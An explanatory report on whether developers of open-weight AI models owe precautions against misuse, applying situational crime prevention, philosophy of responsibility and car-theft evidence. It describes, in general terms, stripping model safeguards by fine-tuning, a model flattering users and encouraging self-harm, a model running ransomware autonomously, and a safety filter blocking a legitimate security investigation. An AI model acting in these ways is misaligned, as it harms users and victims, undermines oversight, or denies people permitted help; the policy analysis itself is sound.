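# Should AI developers answer for misuse of the models they release? The argument from structural prevention

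## Released models, the people who change them, and what structural prevention means

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and change. People use them to translate, take medical notes, write software and do research. Some people also use them to defraud strangers or make sexual images of people they know, and they may use a copy that someone else has altered. The organisation that trained the model took no part in the alteration and may never hear of it, but it decided to publish the model and could probably have guessed what some people would do with it.

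The argument from structural prevention is one argument for holding developers responsible for misuse of the models they release. Societies reduce crime partly by changing products and places so that crimes are harder to commit, and they sometimes require manufacturers to make these changes. On this argument, a developer who releases a model that others will foreseeably modify and misuse should likewise have to make that misuse harder before release.

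### What a developer gives up with the weights

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. During training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text or images and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its output. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about three trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does.

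Many well-known models run only on their developers' computers, and people use them through a chat window or an API (a channel between one piece of software and another). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a spectrum of release options. It runs from models that outsiders cannot access, through chat applications, APIs and fine-tuning services, to models with downloadable weights, and finally to models whose developers also publish the training data and code. The term "open source" properly belongs near that final end, so "open-weight" is more accurate for most of the models people download. Publishing the weights is the important step for accountability, because the developer can no longer withdraw or monitor the model afterward. In this report, "released model" means a model whose weights are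 public.

*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on 23 October 2026 that Moonshot was offering the model only through its own API and had promised to release the full weights by 4 November. For those twelve days Moonshot had the powers of any host. It could look for patterns of abuse in the requests, close a customer's account, screen questions and answers with separate filter programs, replace the model with a corrected version overnight, or shut it down. Since releasing the weights on 4 November, Moonshot has had those powers over its own service but not over other people's copies.

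Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe the controls developers lose when they release a model's weights. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but a user who runs the model at home can leave them out, and the developer has no account to ban. The paper also compares how far OpenAI can withdraw two of its models. In April 2025, the company returned its hosted model GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside testers found that an update flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, a released model with more than three million downloads a month from a single site. Developers can also publish a corrected version of a released model, but they cannot make anyone adopt it.

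Releasing a model's weights also takes away a government's power to withdraw it. Washington pulled Anthropic's hosted model Fable 5 in June 2026, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. Had the weights been public, such an order would not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call release one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. They also note that a host can put a hidden mark on every image its service produces, while people who run their own copy can skip the marking, which makes their images harder for investigators to trace.

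Hosted models can still be misused. Users trick them with cleverly worded prompts, and thieves could steal the weights. Some control also remains after a model is released. Bengio and colleagues write that if a hosting site takes a model down, that stops many casual wrongdoers, though a motivated person can usually find another copy. The original developer is left mainly with whatever it built into the weights beforehand. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. The tamper resistance of a safeguard in the weights is how much effort a modifier needs to undo it.

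### From Moonshot to the user

The original developer, the organisation that trained the model and decided to release it, makes the largest choices. Moonshot chose the training data, tests, safeguards, licence and release date, and it could have released the model to a small group first. After release, it can still issue guidance and newer versions, and listen when somebody reports a problem.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, or CivitAI for image models, store and distribute models. They set the rules for what people may upload and can delete models that break them. Some also run models for visitors on their own servers, which lets them monitor that use much as a developer can on its own service.

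A modifier is anyone who changes a released model, for good or ill, and who may then publish the changed version. The modifier picks the new training examples and decides whether to keep the safeguards. Moonshot did something similar when it made K3.1 Pro by further training its earlier model, Kimi K3. Few private individuals could do the same to a model of three trillion weights, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from the very largest models to come mainly from well-resourced people. But they add that one altered copy, once shared, can reach many users who could never have made it.

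An app builder puts the original or altered model into a product and can add filters, restrict the product to one task, or give people a button for reporting abuse. The user decides what to ask for and what to do with the answer.

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, describes what each party in this chain can do about AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent). The original developer can screen the training data. Developers and modifiers can both add content filters, hosting sites can remove models built to make such images, and app builders can detect the images and take reports. Social networks can then limit how far an image spreads. The paper warns that with so many parties involved, no one may take responsibility.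 With a closed model, a single company often holds most of these positions, so it is at least clear whom to ask.

### Three acts that people call misuse

People use the word "misuse" for quite different acts, and a safeguard that works against one may do nothing against another.

People can misuse a model without modifying it. A fraudster who asks for two hundred polite emails in the style of a bank needs no technical skill, and each email looks innocent on its own. Tricking the model with a clever prompt is also misuse of this kind, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

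Removing the safeguards is a separate act. The modifier trains the model on examples in which it complies with requests it would otherwise refuse, or edits the weights directly, until the refusals stop. This need not add any ability, since if the weights already held a hacking technique, the change only makes it available on request. The change need not be malicious either. Security researchers may do it to find out what an attacker would get, and Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can weaken safeguards without anyone intending it.

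A modifier can also train a model to do something harmful that it could not do before. For example, a modifier with photographs of a classmate can teach an image model to draw her. Casper and colleagues note that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that modifiers have published thousands of text models with the safeguards trained out.

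A developer's blame for misuse depends partly on whether someone has changed the model. If a user does harm with an unchanged model, the developer made the whole tool, though the user chose to misuse it. If someone modified the model to add the harmful ability, the developer has a better defence, because that person made part of the tool. The defence is still incomplete, because the developer had some influence over how easily others could add such abilities.

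### Structural prevention and a few neighbouring terms

Structural prevention means reducing wrongdoing by changing products, places and opportunities, rather than relying only on punishing offenders. For example, the foil seal under the cap of a medicine bottle makes tampering harder, and the next customer notices if the foil is torn. Unlike punishment, the seal works before anyone is poisoned, and nobody needs to know who the poisoner might be. The manufacturer can fit the seal far more cheaply than each customer could test the pills. Car immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting without the right key, are another example.

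In this report, structural prevention means changing products, places and opportunities. Criminologists mostly call this situational prevention, a term that goes back to work at the British Home Office in the 1970s. Some writers reserve the word "structural" for tackling the deeper causes of crime, such as poverty or bad schooling, and that may well be the better use of public money in many places.

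Situational measures can raise the effort an offence takes, raise the offender's risk of getting caught, cut the reward, reduce provocation or remove excuses. A company that hosts a model can raise both effort and risk because it sees what its customers do. After release, the original developer no longer sees how people use the model, so it can do little except raise effort. The standard worry about such measures is displacement, in which blocked wrongdoing shifts to another target, tool, place or method. With AI models, the obvious form is switching to another developer's model.

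Foreseeable misuse is misuse that a reasonable developer would expect at the time of release. The developer of an image model can expect that some users will try to make fake nude images of people they know, even without knowing which users will do it or when.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If three similar models are already downloadable, a fourth may add very little, though Bengio and colleagues caution that small increases can add up to a large one over many releases.

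An intervening act is another person's free choice that comes between someone's conduct and the resulting harm. If one person removes a released model's safeguards and a user then blackmails someone with its output, both choices are intervening acts. People disagree about how much such choices reduce the original developer's responsibility.

Judges in negligence cases also ask about reasonable care, the precautions that a sensible person in the same position would take.

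### Why the question is live

Responsibility for the misuse of released models matters largely because these models are capable. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of each leading open-weight model by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

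These figures may somewhat understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Raschka points out that laboratories may also have stronger models that they have not released. Still, all these estimates are in months. Roughly speaking, downloadable models will soon be able to do what hosted models can do today, but without a developer monitoring their use. The lag also gives developers of downloadable models some time to see how people have misused hosted ones, which makes it harder for them to claim that similar misuse surprised them.

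The case for releasing weights anyway is strong. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and released weights let universities, small firms and poorer countries build on work they could never have paid for. They can adapt a model to a minority language that no large company supports. A hospital can run one on its own machines and keep patients' records on site. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, and some research into how models work is impossible without the weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. Tse and colleagues add that openness spreads power over AI beyond a few companies and countries. Most of these benefits depend on the freedom to run and change the model, as does misuse, so a developer who makes harmful changes harder may also make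 some useful ones harder.

The debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the American frontier, made the dispute very public in July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports followed that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Nvidia, Amazon and, a little late, OpenAI. Hugging Face and GitHub also signed. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that open models make more useful, which is a reason to read the letter as advocacy but not to think it wrong.

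The signatories argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede "real and distinct risks" because the original developer loses control of the weights, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that prohibition is the wrong response because defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and many independent testers will find more flaws than a few companies.

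Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Three days after the letter, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a "public good" and agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control. He also argued that a ban on use by American businesses would affect the wrong people, since those who plan attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

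Amodei disagreed with the letter about safety. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. He proposed mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

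Amodei seems to have the stronger argument on the narrow point about defenders and attackers, because the answer plausibly differs between disease and software, which people can patch in days. But he and the signatories were arguing about bans and tests. Neither side addressed who should answer for the harm when a user hurts someone with a model that a modifier has changed. Bengio and colleagues had listed this as unclear five months earlier.

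## The argument for developer duties, step by step, and the main objections

The argument from structural prevention has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Changing products, places and opportunities prevents some wrongdoing that punishment does not.
2. Whoever can make such a change cheaply and effectively has a duty to make it.
3. Before release, the original developer of an open-weight model can make such changes cheaply and effectively.
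4. The developer can foresee the misuse.
5. So the developer owes precautions before release, and should answer for leaving them out.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the whole argument. It examines open-weight video generators and the sexual deepfakes people make with them. It concludes that developers who release a capable generator without filtering its training data or adding later safeguards "foreseeably contribute" to harm they could have reduced.

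### Which steps are facts and which are morals

The claim that opportunity affects crime is empirical, and it was once unpopular. Clarke (2012) recalls in *Opportunity makes the thief* that criminologists fought over situational prevention because it aimed to reduce opportunities rather than change offenders' dispositions. Critics said that crime would simply move elsewhere, and field studies can measure how often it does.

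The claim that developers are well placed to act is also empirical. It is strongest on timing, since a release is irreversible, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats every action before it as all the more important for that reason. The claim that developers can act "cheaply and effectively" is weaker. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the techniques for reducing risk from open-weight models immature. If someone modifying a model can remove in an afternoon any safeguard built into its weights, the argument cannot require developers to build those safeguards in.

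But some precautions do not depend on durable safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues suggest a developer could first offer a model through an API, then let outsiders fine-tune it on the developer's own servers, and publish the weights only after seeing what people tried to do with it.

Foreseeability is partly factual and partly moral, because it depends on what people do with models and on what a reasonable developer ought to expect. The same November 2025 update reports that people have fine-tuned many open-weight models for harmful tasks. But interviewees in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) said that open systems are so malleable that nobody can easily predict what will become of them. These claims can both be true, because they describe misuse at different levels of detail. The developer of an image generator cannot predict which app a stranger will build with it, but it can expect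 some users to make fake nudes, because users did so with Stable Diffusion within months of its release in August 2022.

Other misuse is unforeseeable. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, imagine a toolmaker who builds an AI agent for testing computer security and fits it with the best safeguards of the day. Later a user swaps in a newer language model, which gets around those safeguards in a way nobody could have anticipated. They argue that blaming the toolmaker would backdate accountability to a time when the toolmaker could neither know nor act. A developer can hardly make this argument about a kind of misuse that is already in the news. A harm can also be foreseeable before it has ever happened. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes this point about catastrophes, arguing that the fact that open-weight models have not yet caused one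 is not evidence that they are safe.

The premise that ability creates a duty is the only purely moral one, so field data cannot establish it. Petersen, a philosopher who has written a book on the ethics of situational prevention, points out that a measure can prevent crime and still be wrong.

### Does being able to prevent a crime create a duty to prevent it?

The premise is too strong as it stands. Your neighbour could probably prevent some burglaries by spending two minutes checking your back door every night, but she does not owe you that.

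As early as 1980, British officials distinguished the ability to prevent crime from the responsibility to do so. In a Home Office study quoted in Garland's *The Limits of the Sovereign State* (1996), they told policymakers to look for people or organisations with the competence to reduce criminal opportunities, and then to ask separately whether those people or organisations had a responsibility to do so and whether anyone could enforce it.

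Developers differ from the neighbour in that they supply the thing people misuse, and usually gain from supplying it. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are otherwise sceptical of making models safe, write that developers should morally bear some of the costs of harmful uses because they profit from the beneficial ones. A better premise, less sweeping but sufficient for the argument, would therefore be that someone who supplies a product and can foresee that others will misuse it should take precautions that are a small burden compared with the harm they prevent.

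Calling the developer complicit would mostly not support the same conclusion. A shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to a man who has just told her which house he plans to break into is plausibly complicit in the burglary. If she sells a hundred crowbars a year and knows from the newspaper that burglars use a few of them, she is not complicit in each break-in. Original developers usually have this statistical kind of knowledge. Complicity fits better where the product has a bad purpose, as with a modifier who trains and publishes a model for undressing women in photographs.

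A developer might also say that it foresaw the misuse but did not intend it, a distinction many philosophers think matters. The doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, permits an act with a bad side effect if the person does not intend that effect as a goal or a means and the good at stake is important enough. A company that releases a model for hospitals and translators, knowing that some people will use it for fraud, may well pass this test. But many defenders of the doctrine also expect people to reduce the side effect where they reasonably can. Not wanting the villagers dead does not excuse a bomber pilot who could have spared them by flying an hour later. So the doctrine helps a developer much more in defending the release of the weights than in defending the omission of a cheap safeguard.

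The user's free choice is a harder problem for the argument. If a competent adult decides to blackmail someone, he is responsible for the blackmail, whatever software he used. Happe and colleagues make a similar point using a rule from the law of principals and agents, under which someone who hands a task to an autonomous system stays responsible for what it foreseeably does and can never pass all of that responsibility to the company that made the model.

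But one person's responsibility for a harm does not rule out another's. Suppose a school caretaker leaves the chemistry store unlocked over a weekend, and a pupil steals acid and burns someone with it. The pupil acted freely, but the caretaker still failed at his job, because the lock was there to stop people who freely choose to steal. If other people's free choices always cancelled such duties, nobody would have a duty to lock anything.

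The caretaker example is limited because he took on his duty with the job, while a developer has no such contract with the public. The case for a developer's duty therefore still has to rest on supplying a risky product. The example does show that a later crime doesn't cancel such a duty, if the developer has one.

Happe and colleagues discuss a much broader view, the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of distributed moral responsibility. By default, it assigns full responsibility to everyone who was causally relevant to an outcome, whatever they intended. That includes the original developer, and it seems to include the chip manufacturer and the academics who published the training method. Other considerations can override this default, but starting with everyone fully responsible doesn't help much in deciding who should do what before a release.

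### Owing precautions and deserving blame

Developer duties would not make a software company guilty of a stranger's crime, though much of the resistance to them comes from the belief that they would. A person who has a swimming pool and no fence is at fault even if no child falls in. If the pool has a good fence and a determined teenager climbs it and drowns, the owner may have done nothing wrong. Likewise, whether a developer has met its duty depends on what the developer did, not on whether someone later committed a crime.

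Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) gives a useful account of what "answering" might mean here. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if he caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against it. Answering means giving one's reasons, and it does not imply fault. Kiener borrows Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The parents can demand an account from the driver, and it would be callous of him to shrug and call it bad luck. Yet it may be enough for him to say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. Kiener thinks that harm involving AI usually leaves many people answerable at once, including the engineers, testers and users.

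On this view, a woman whose face appears in a pornographic video could reasonably ask the developer of the underlying model what it filtered out, what it tested and why it released the weights when it did. A critic can deny that the developer caused the harm, because the lorry driver hit the child himself, whereas a stranger made the video, perhaps with a model that someone else had modified. Defenders of the structural argument can avoid this dispute by holding the developer answerable for its own omission, which was nobody else's choice. Whether the developer must also pay for the harm is a question of legal causation, on which courts have their own rules.

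Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, in *When AI Moves Downstream*, reach a similar position from computer ethics. They accept, for some cases, the suggestion that a programmer is responsible for software roughly as a parent is for a child, and can feel ashamed of what it does without being to blame. But they insist that developers must carefully anticipate problems and reduce the risks before release, and they think a developer who skips this work is more directly accountable.

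Even if developers have a duty, it does not follow that the state should enforce it. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, complain that theorists who appeal to "the harm principle" to justify coercion have often conflated two principles. It would be easy to make a similar mistake here by moving from "releasing this model without safeguards was wrong" to "a rule requiring safeguards would prevent harm". A rule might prevent harm mainly by restricting developers who were doing nothing wrong, and some wrongful releases may not be worth policing.

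### Responsibility and control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, thinks the debate focuses too much on the decision to release. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he argues that open weights divide control among the developer, the hosting site, the product builder and the user, and that each should answer for the choices it controls. If someone runs a fraudulent website on Drupal, the site owner is responsible for the fraud, and the Drupal project is not to blame merely for supplying the code. But the project controls how it handles a security flaw, so it keeps the flaw private while preparing a fix and then tells site owners to upgrade. Similarly, a language model can write a command that deletes a database, but the people who built the product around the model decide whether that command can run.

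This is a good principle, and it supports the argument more than it hurts it. Buytaert himself says the developer controls training, testing, documentation and release, and he wants developers to have legal obligations for testing and release decisions. But he thinks a government should block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Fraud and ordinary abuse would not count as catastrophic. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed that line, though he believed one eventually would. Most precautions, such as filtering training data, don't have to meet his test for blocking a release, because the developer can still publish the model.

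Grodzinsky and colleagues hold that open-source developers' lack of control over their users increases their ethical responsibility. This is compatible with Buytaert's view, though it sounds like the opposite, if we measure control at the moment of release. A man who lets his dog off the lead in a playground can't defend himself by saying he had no control over it a minute later, because he chose to let go. Read this way, the control principle also sets a sensible limit. The developer answers for what it could have done up to the release date, but not for the permissions that somebody else gives the model in their own product two years later.

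### Whether safety can be built into a model

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that control over a model brings much control over its misuse. They point out that a phishing email may only say that a project is due and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harmful content is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so developers would have to stop the model from writing emails to stop it from writing phishing emails. They say the same of disinformation, since a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context himself. They conclude that defences belong mainly where attacks arrive, in email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

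*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (Cullen, 2024) argues in reply that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. That is right, but it leaves open which measures belong in the model and which in the system.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own exceptions are more informative. They agree that models should refuse to make child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They first put non-consensual intimate imagery in the same class, but withdrew it after a reader objected that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented. They added that a developer may still reasonably block all nudity, whereas blocking all emails would be hard to justify. The difference is how much legitimate use each precaution would destroy. Blocking nudity to prevent fake nudes would destroy some, but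 blocking emails to prevent phishing would destroy nearly all. The argument from structural prevention therefore has to be made separately for each kind of misuse, and it probably fails for phishing.

Their point about missing context is also weaker now than in 2024, when they were writing about models that mostly produced text on request. Happe and colleagues report that in July 2026 JadePuffer became the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself. A model that breaks into a network and demands the ransom has far more of the plan in its context than one that wrote a polite email. That context is of limited help with released models, because someone modifying the model can train out its refusals however much context it has. For released models, it is more useful to ask whether the harmful ability needs to be in the weights at all.

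### "Someone else would release it anyway"

Grodzinsky and colleagues recount researchers' interviews with developers of an open-source deepfake tool, who saw their own part as insignificant. They thought that if they stopped, others would carry on or a similar project would replace it.

The more defensible version of this thought appeals to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools already allow. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) examined seven kinds of misuse, from scams to biological weapons. They found that past studies mostly had not clearly compared open models with closed ones or with older technology such as web search. When they made the comparison themselves, they judged the marginal risk low for automatically finding software flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the group found it substantial for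 non-consensual intimate imagery.

Such judgements go out of date quickly, and the comparison can mislead when many developers make it in turn. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Withholding gpt-oss-120b would therefore have done little to limit access to this knowledge. But the best models on that test were also within five points of the estimated score of human experts. A series of releases can raise the help available to the public from a novice's level to an expert's, even if each release adds almost nothing to the one before.

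Kamachee and colleagues use the name "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument for the general excuse that the next developer needn't bother preventing misuse when models that allow it are already widely available. One such model family is Wan2.x, open-weight video models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which people use heavily for sexual content. One answer is that small obstacles stop casual offenders, and many people who make fake nudes are minors. The paper cites research on digital piracy which found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, although anyone determined could still find the copies.

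The piracy comparison suggests that imperfect barriers reduce wrongdoing. It is weaker evidence that one developer's barrier does so when a rival's unguarded model is easy to get, because the search engines, authorities and companies in that example acted together.

They also answer that early choices matter because a careless release can shape what others build for years. The benefit of a careful release therefore extends beyond the people who download it. LAION-5B, a huge public collection of images from the web, came out in March 2022. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, and its makers published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then, developers had used the original to train models that people still use.

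"Someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse for wrongdoing. A man who buys stolen bicycles cannot defend himself by pointing to the other buyers. But the premise at issue concerns precautions that work, and nobody has a duty to take a precaution that achieves nothing. The duty therefore seems heaviest for the developer whose model is the first or the best at something dangerous, and lighter for the maker of a fourth similar model. If all four developers make the same excuse, the remedy is a rule that binds all of them.

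### Tools with many good uses

People don't blame the inventor of the word processor when someone uses one to write a ransom note. Grodzinsky and colleagues have a scheme in which a developer's responsibility for misuse depends on features of the software. Someone who writes a good compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, has little responsibility for what other people compile. Someone who writes DNA-matching software has more, because it serves a special purpose and handles sensitive data. AI is hard to place in this scheme. Its general purpose is a reason to assign the developer less responsibility, but its riskiness, the developer's choice of training data and the lack of control over who uses it are reasons to assign more.

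Safeguards can also block legitimate uses. Happe and colleagues report that when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face wanted to investigate using Anthropic's model Opus. Opus's cybersecurity safeguards blocked the request, so Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model. Kapoor and colleagues describe researchers who needed a model without safety filters because they were simulating how people behave online, including how they insult each other.

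These cases count against some precautions much more than others. Knowledge of how to break into a computer is nearly the same as knowledge of how to defend one, so removing it also hinders defenders. A video model trained without pornography can still make most of the videos that most people want. There is still a loss, since Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that consenting adults might have ethical uses for sexual content. A duty limited to precautions whose burden is small compared with the harm can account for this if somebody counts the lost uses. Developers and regulators will be tempted to skip that step, because the people who lose a useful tool are harder to find than a victim.

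### A public task in private hands

Even a cheap and effective precaution may be someone else's responsibility. Garland describes how British governments, faced with high crime rates they could not bring down, tried to get manufacturers, shops, parents and many others to help prevent crime. He calls this "responsibilization". Officials usually relied on persuasion, as when they talked car makers into building in better security, but they sometimes considered threats. One proposal would have charged shops for prosecuting shoplifters, so that the shops would try harder to prevent theft. Garland denies that the state was simply offloading its work, since it kept its police and prisons and took on a new coordinating role. But he thinks the strategy weakens the idea that the state is the public's main protector.

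The burdens can also fall on people who have done nothing wrong. *Ethical and Social Perspectives on Situational Crime Prevention* (2000), a collection edited by Andrew von Hirsch, David Garland and Alison Wakefield, examines whether preventive measures unduly limit freedom of movement or subject everyday life to intrusive scrutiny, and how to tell acceptable measures from unacceptable ones. For years before it, the debate had mostly been about whether such measures work. In *Seven Misconceptions of Situational Crime Prevention*, Clarke (2005) lists loss of freedom and blaming the victim among the common criticisms, and rejects them.

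The complaint about blaming victims has some force for a shopkeeper who has just been robbed, but very little for a developer, which is the supplier, not the target. The complaint about innocent people is stronger, because although the developer pays for the filtering, honest users are left with a weaker model. Somebody also has to decide what the model should be unable to do. Kapoor and colleagues see open models as beneficial partly because they keep this decision from resting with a few companies. A vague duty to prevent misuse would return much of the decision to those companies, and a nervous company would probably suppress too much.

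That is a strong reason for legislatures to name the misuses they care about and let developers choose the methods, but a weaker reason to impose no duty at all. Police cannot monitor what people do on their own laptops, so once a model is public they can act only against offenders they identify. They should still arrest people who use models for crimes such as blackmail, because filtering a model does not replace enforcement.

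### Cars, guns, chemicals and published knowledge

People on both sides use comparisons, and their choice of comparison often determines their conclusion. Buytaert prefers the comparison with cars. Governments set safety standards for car manufacturers and require drivers to pass a test. They also license bars, which in many American states are liable if they serve a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. Lee (2025) prefers the comparison with guns in *Should We Treat Open-Source AI Like Digital Firearms?*, a student's draft declaration. Looking at four features makes the differences easier to see.

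| Product | Can a user copy it? | Can the maker recall it? | Can a user alter it? | Can the maker make it safer and keep it useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Not in practice | Yes, through registered owners | Yes, with tools and skill | Often |
| Gun | With difficulty | Partly, where records exist | Yes | Only partly |
| Chemical | Rarely, without a laboratory | Only stock that nobody has used | Yes, by mixing or purifying it | Sometimes |
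| Published knowledge | Freely | No | Freely | Sometimes, by delaying or omitting details |
| Released model | Freely | No | Yes, at a cost that rises with its size | It depends on the misuse |

Cars are the best analogy supporting the duty, because an immobiliser stops many thieves and hardly bothers the driver. But the analogy is misleading about what happens after release. A car manufacturer that finds a fault can write to the owners, while a developer may be unable to reach everyone who has its model. A mechanic who disables an immobiliser affects one car, but someone who removes a model's safeguards can publish the altered version for everyone.

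Lee himself acknowledges part of the problem with comparing models to guns. The authorities can track firearms, license their owners and revoke the licences, but nobody can retract a released model, so models are harder to govern in that respect. The comparison also fails because a gun is designed to injure or threaten injury, so its maker can do only so much to prevent harm without making the gun less effective. Most uses of language models have nothing to do with hurting anyone, which leaves developers more room for precautions but also makes heavy restrictions harder to justify.

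Chemicals are a closer analogy for tampering with safeguards. Manufacturers can dilute ammonium nitrate fertiliser with chalk to make it less explosive, and bomb makers have sometimes undone this, much as people remove a model's safeguards. But fertiliser, unlike a released model, is used up, so each new bomb requires more of it, and sellers can limit how much a customer buys and ask who the customer is.

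Published knowledge is the closest comparison to a released model in terms of copying and recall. Security researchers have long disagreed about how to disclose software flaws. Some publish a flaw at once to force a repair, while others warn the software's maker privately and wait. Happe and colleagues explain that waiting works badly for AI agents because a general-purpose agent is not aimed at any particular flaw, so there is nobody in particular to warn. They also note that when governments added intrusion software to an international export-control agreement in 2013, the rules hindered ordinary security research. After protests, the United States declined to adopt the rules as written and negotiators narrowed them. The comparison with published knowledge is weaker on labour, because a reader of a paper on hacking still has to understand it and do the work, while a model can do some of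 the work for a person who understands very little. In the life sciences, where a published method could help someone make a weapon, institutions already review some research before publication, and Happe and colleagues suggest that similar boards could review AI models with dangerous hacking abilities.

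## Field studies of crime prevention

The comparison with car immobilisers supports developer duties only if immobilisers reduce theft. The structural argument's first premise is broader. It holds that changing products, places and opportunities prevents wrongdoing that punishment does not. Researchers have tested this premise in studies of car theft and film piracy, and the best-known evidence comes from studies of suicide.

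### Opportunity as a cause of crime

Situational prevention grew out of British Home Office research in the 1960s and 1970s on whether treatment could reform young offenders. The results were discouraging, but the researchers noticed a pattern, which Clarke recalls in *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997). Whether a youth ran away from a training school, or offended while living there, seemed to depend more on how the school was run than on his personality or background.

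Ronald Clarke, who became the theory's main architect, concluded that criminologists had confused explaining crime with explaining criminals. A crime needs an opportunity as well as a willing person. A lock makes theft harder, a camera makes it riskier, and an ink tag that ruins a stolen shirt makes it less rewarding. Clarke later added measures that remove excuses, because people also consider how wrong an act feels.

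He insisted that each measure should target a very specific crime. In one British city, burglars who wanted cash or jewellery mostly walked to older houses near the centre, while burglars who wanted televisions drove to newer suburbs and needed somewhere discreet to park. Better locks suited the older houses, and making parking places easier to see suited the suburbs. If two kinds of burglary need different remedies, evidence about fake nudes is probably of little use for understanding phishing.

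Clarke also denies that situational measures work only on petty or impulsive crime. He credits baggage screening with almost eliminating aircraft hijackings, and caller identification with substantially reducing obscene phone calls in New Jersey. His book is a collection of successes, as its subtitle indicates, so these cases show that the approach can work but not how often it does.

Clarke (1980), in *Situational crime prevention*, described an early form of the worry about displacement, in which a blocked impulse to offend comes out on another occasion, perhaps in a more harmful form. A fair test of a preventive measure therefore has to count displaced crimes as well as prevented ones.

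### Immobilisers in the Netherlands

The best study of a product change does count both. Immobilisers prevent hot-wiring, once a common way to steal cars. In November 1995 the European Union ordered manufacturers to fit them in every new passenger car from October 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used the order as a natural experiment. People who buy their own security devices differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. After the mandate, a car had an immobiliser because of when it was built, whether or not its owner worried about theft.

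One study of engine immobilisers used Dutch records of stolen and registered cars from 1995 to 2008 to compare cars of the same model built before and after the device became standard. It covered 24 common models and adjusted for each car's age and the general trend in theft. Each year, thieves stole an average of 1.87 per 1,000 cars with the device and 3.89 per 1,000 without it. After the adjustments, the estimated reduction in risk was 72 percent. Part of that difference arose because thieves turned to older cars, whose theft rate rose by 26 percent, and the estimated net reduction was 46 percent.

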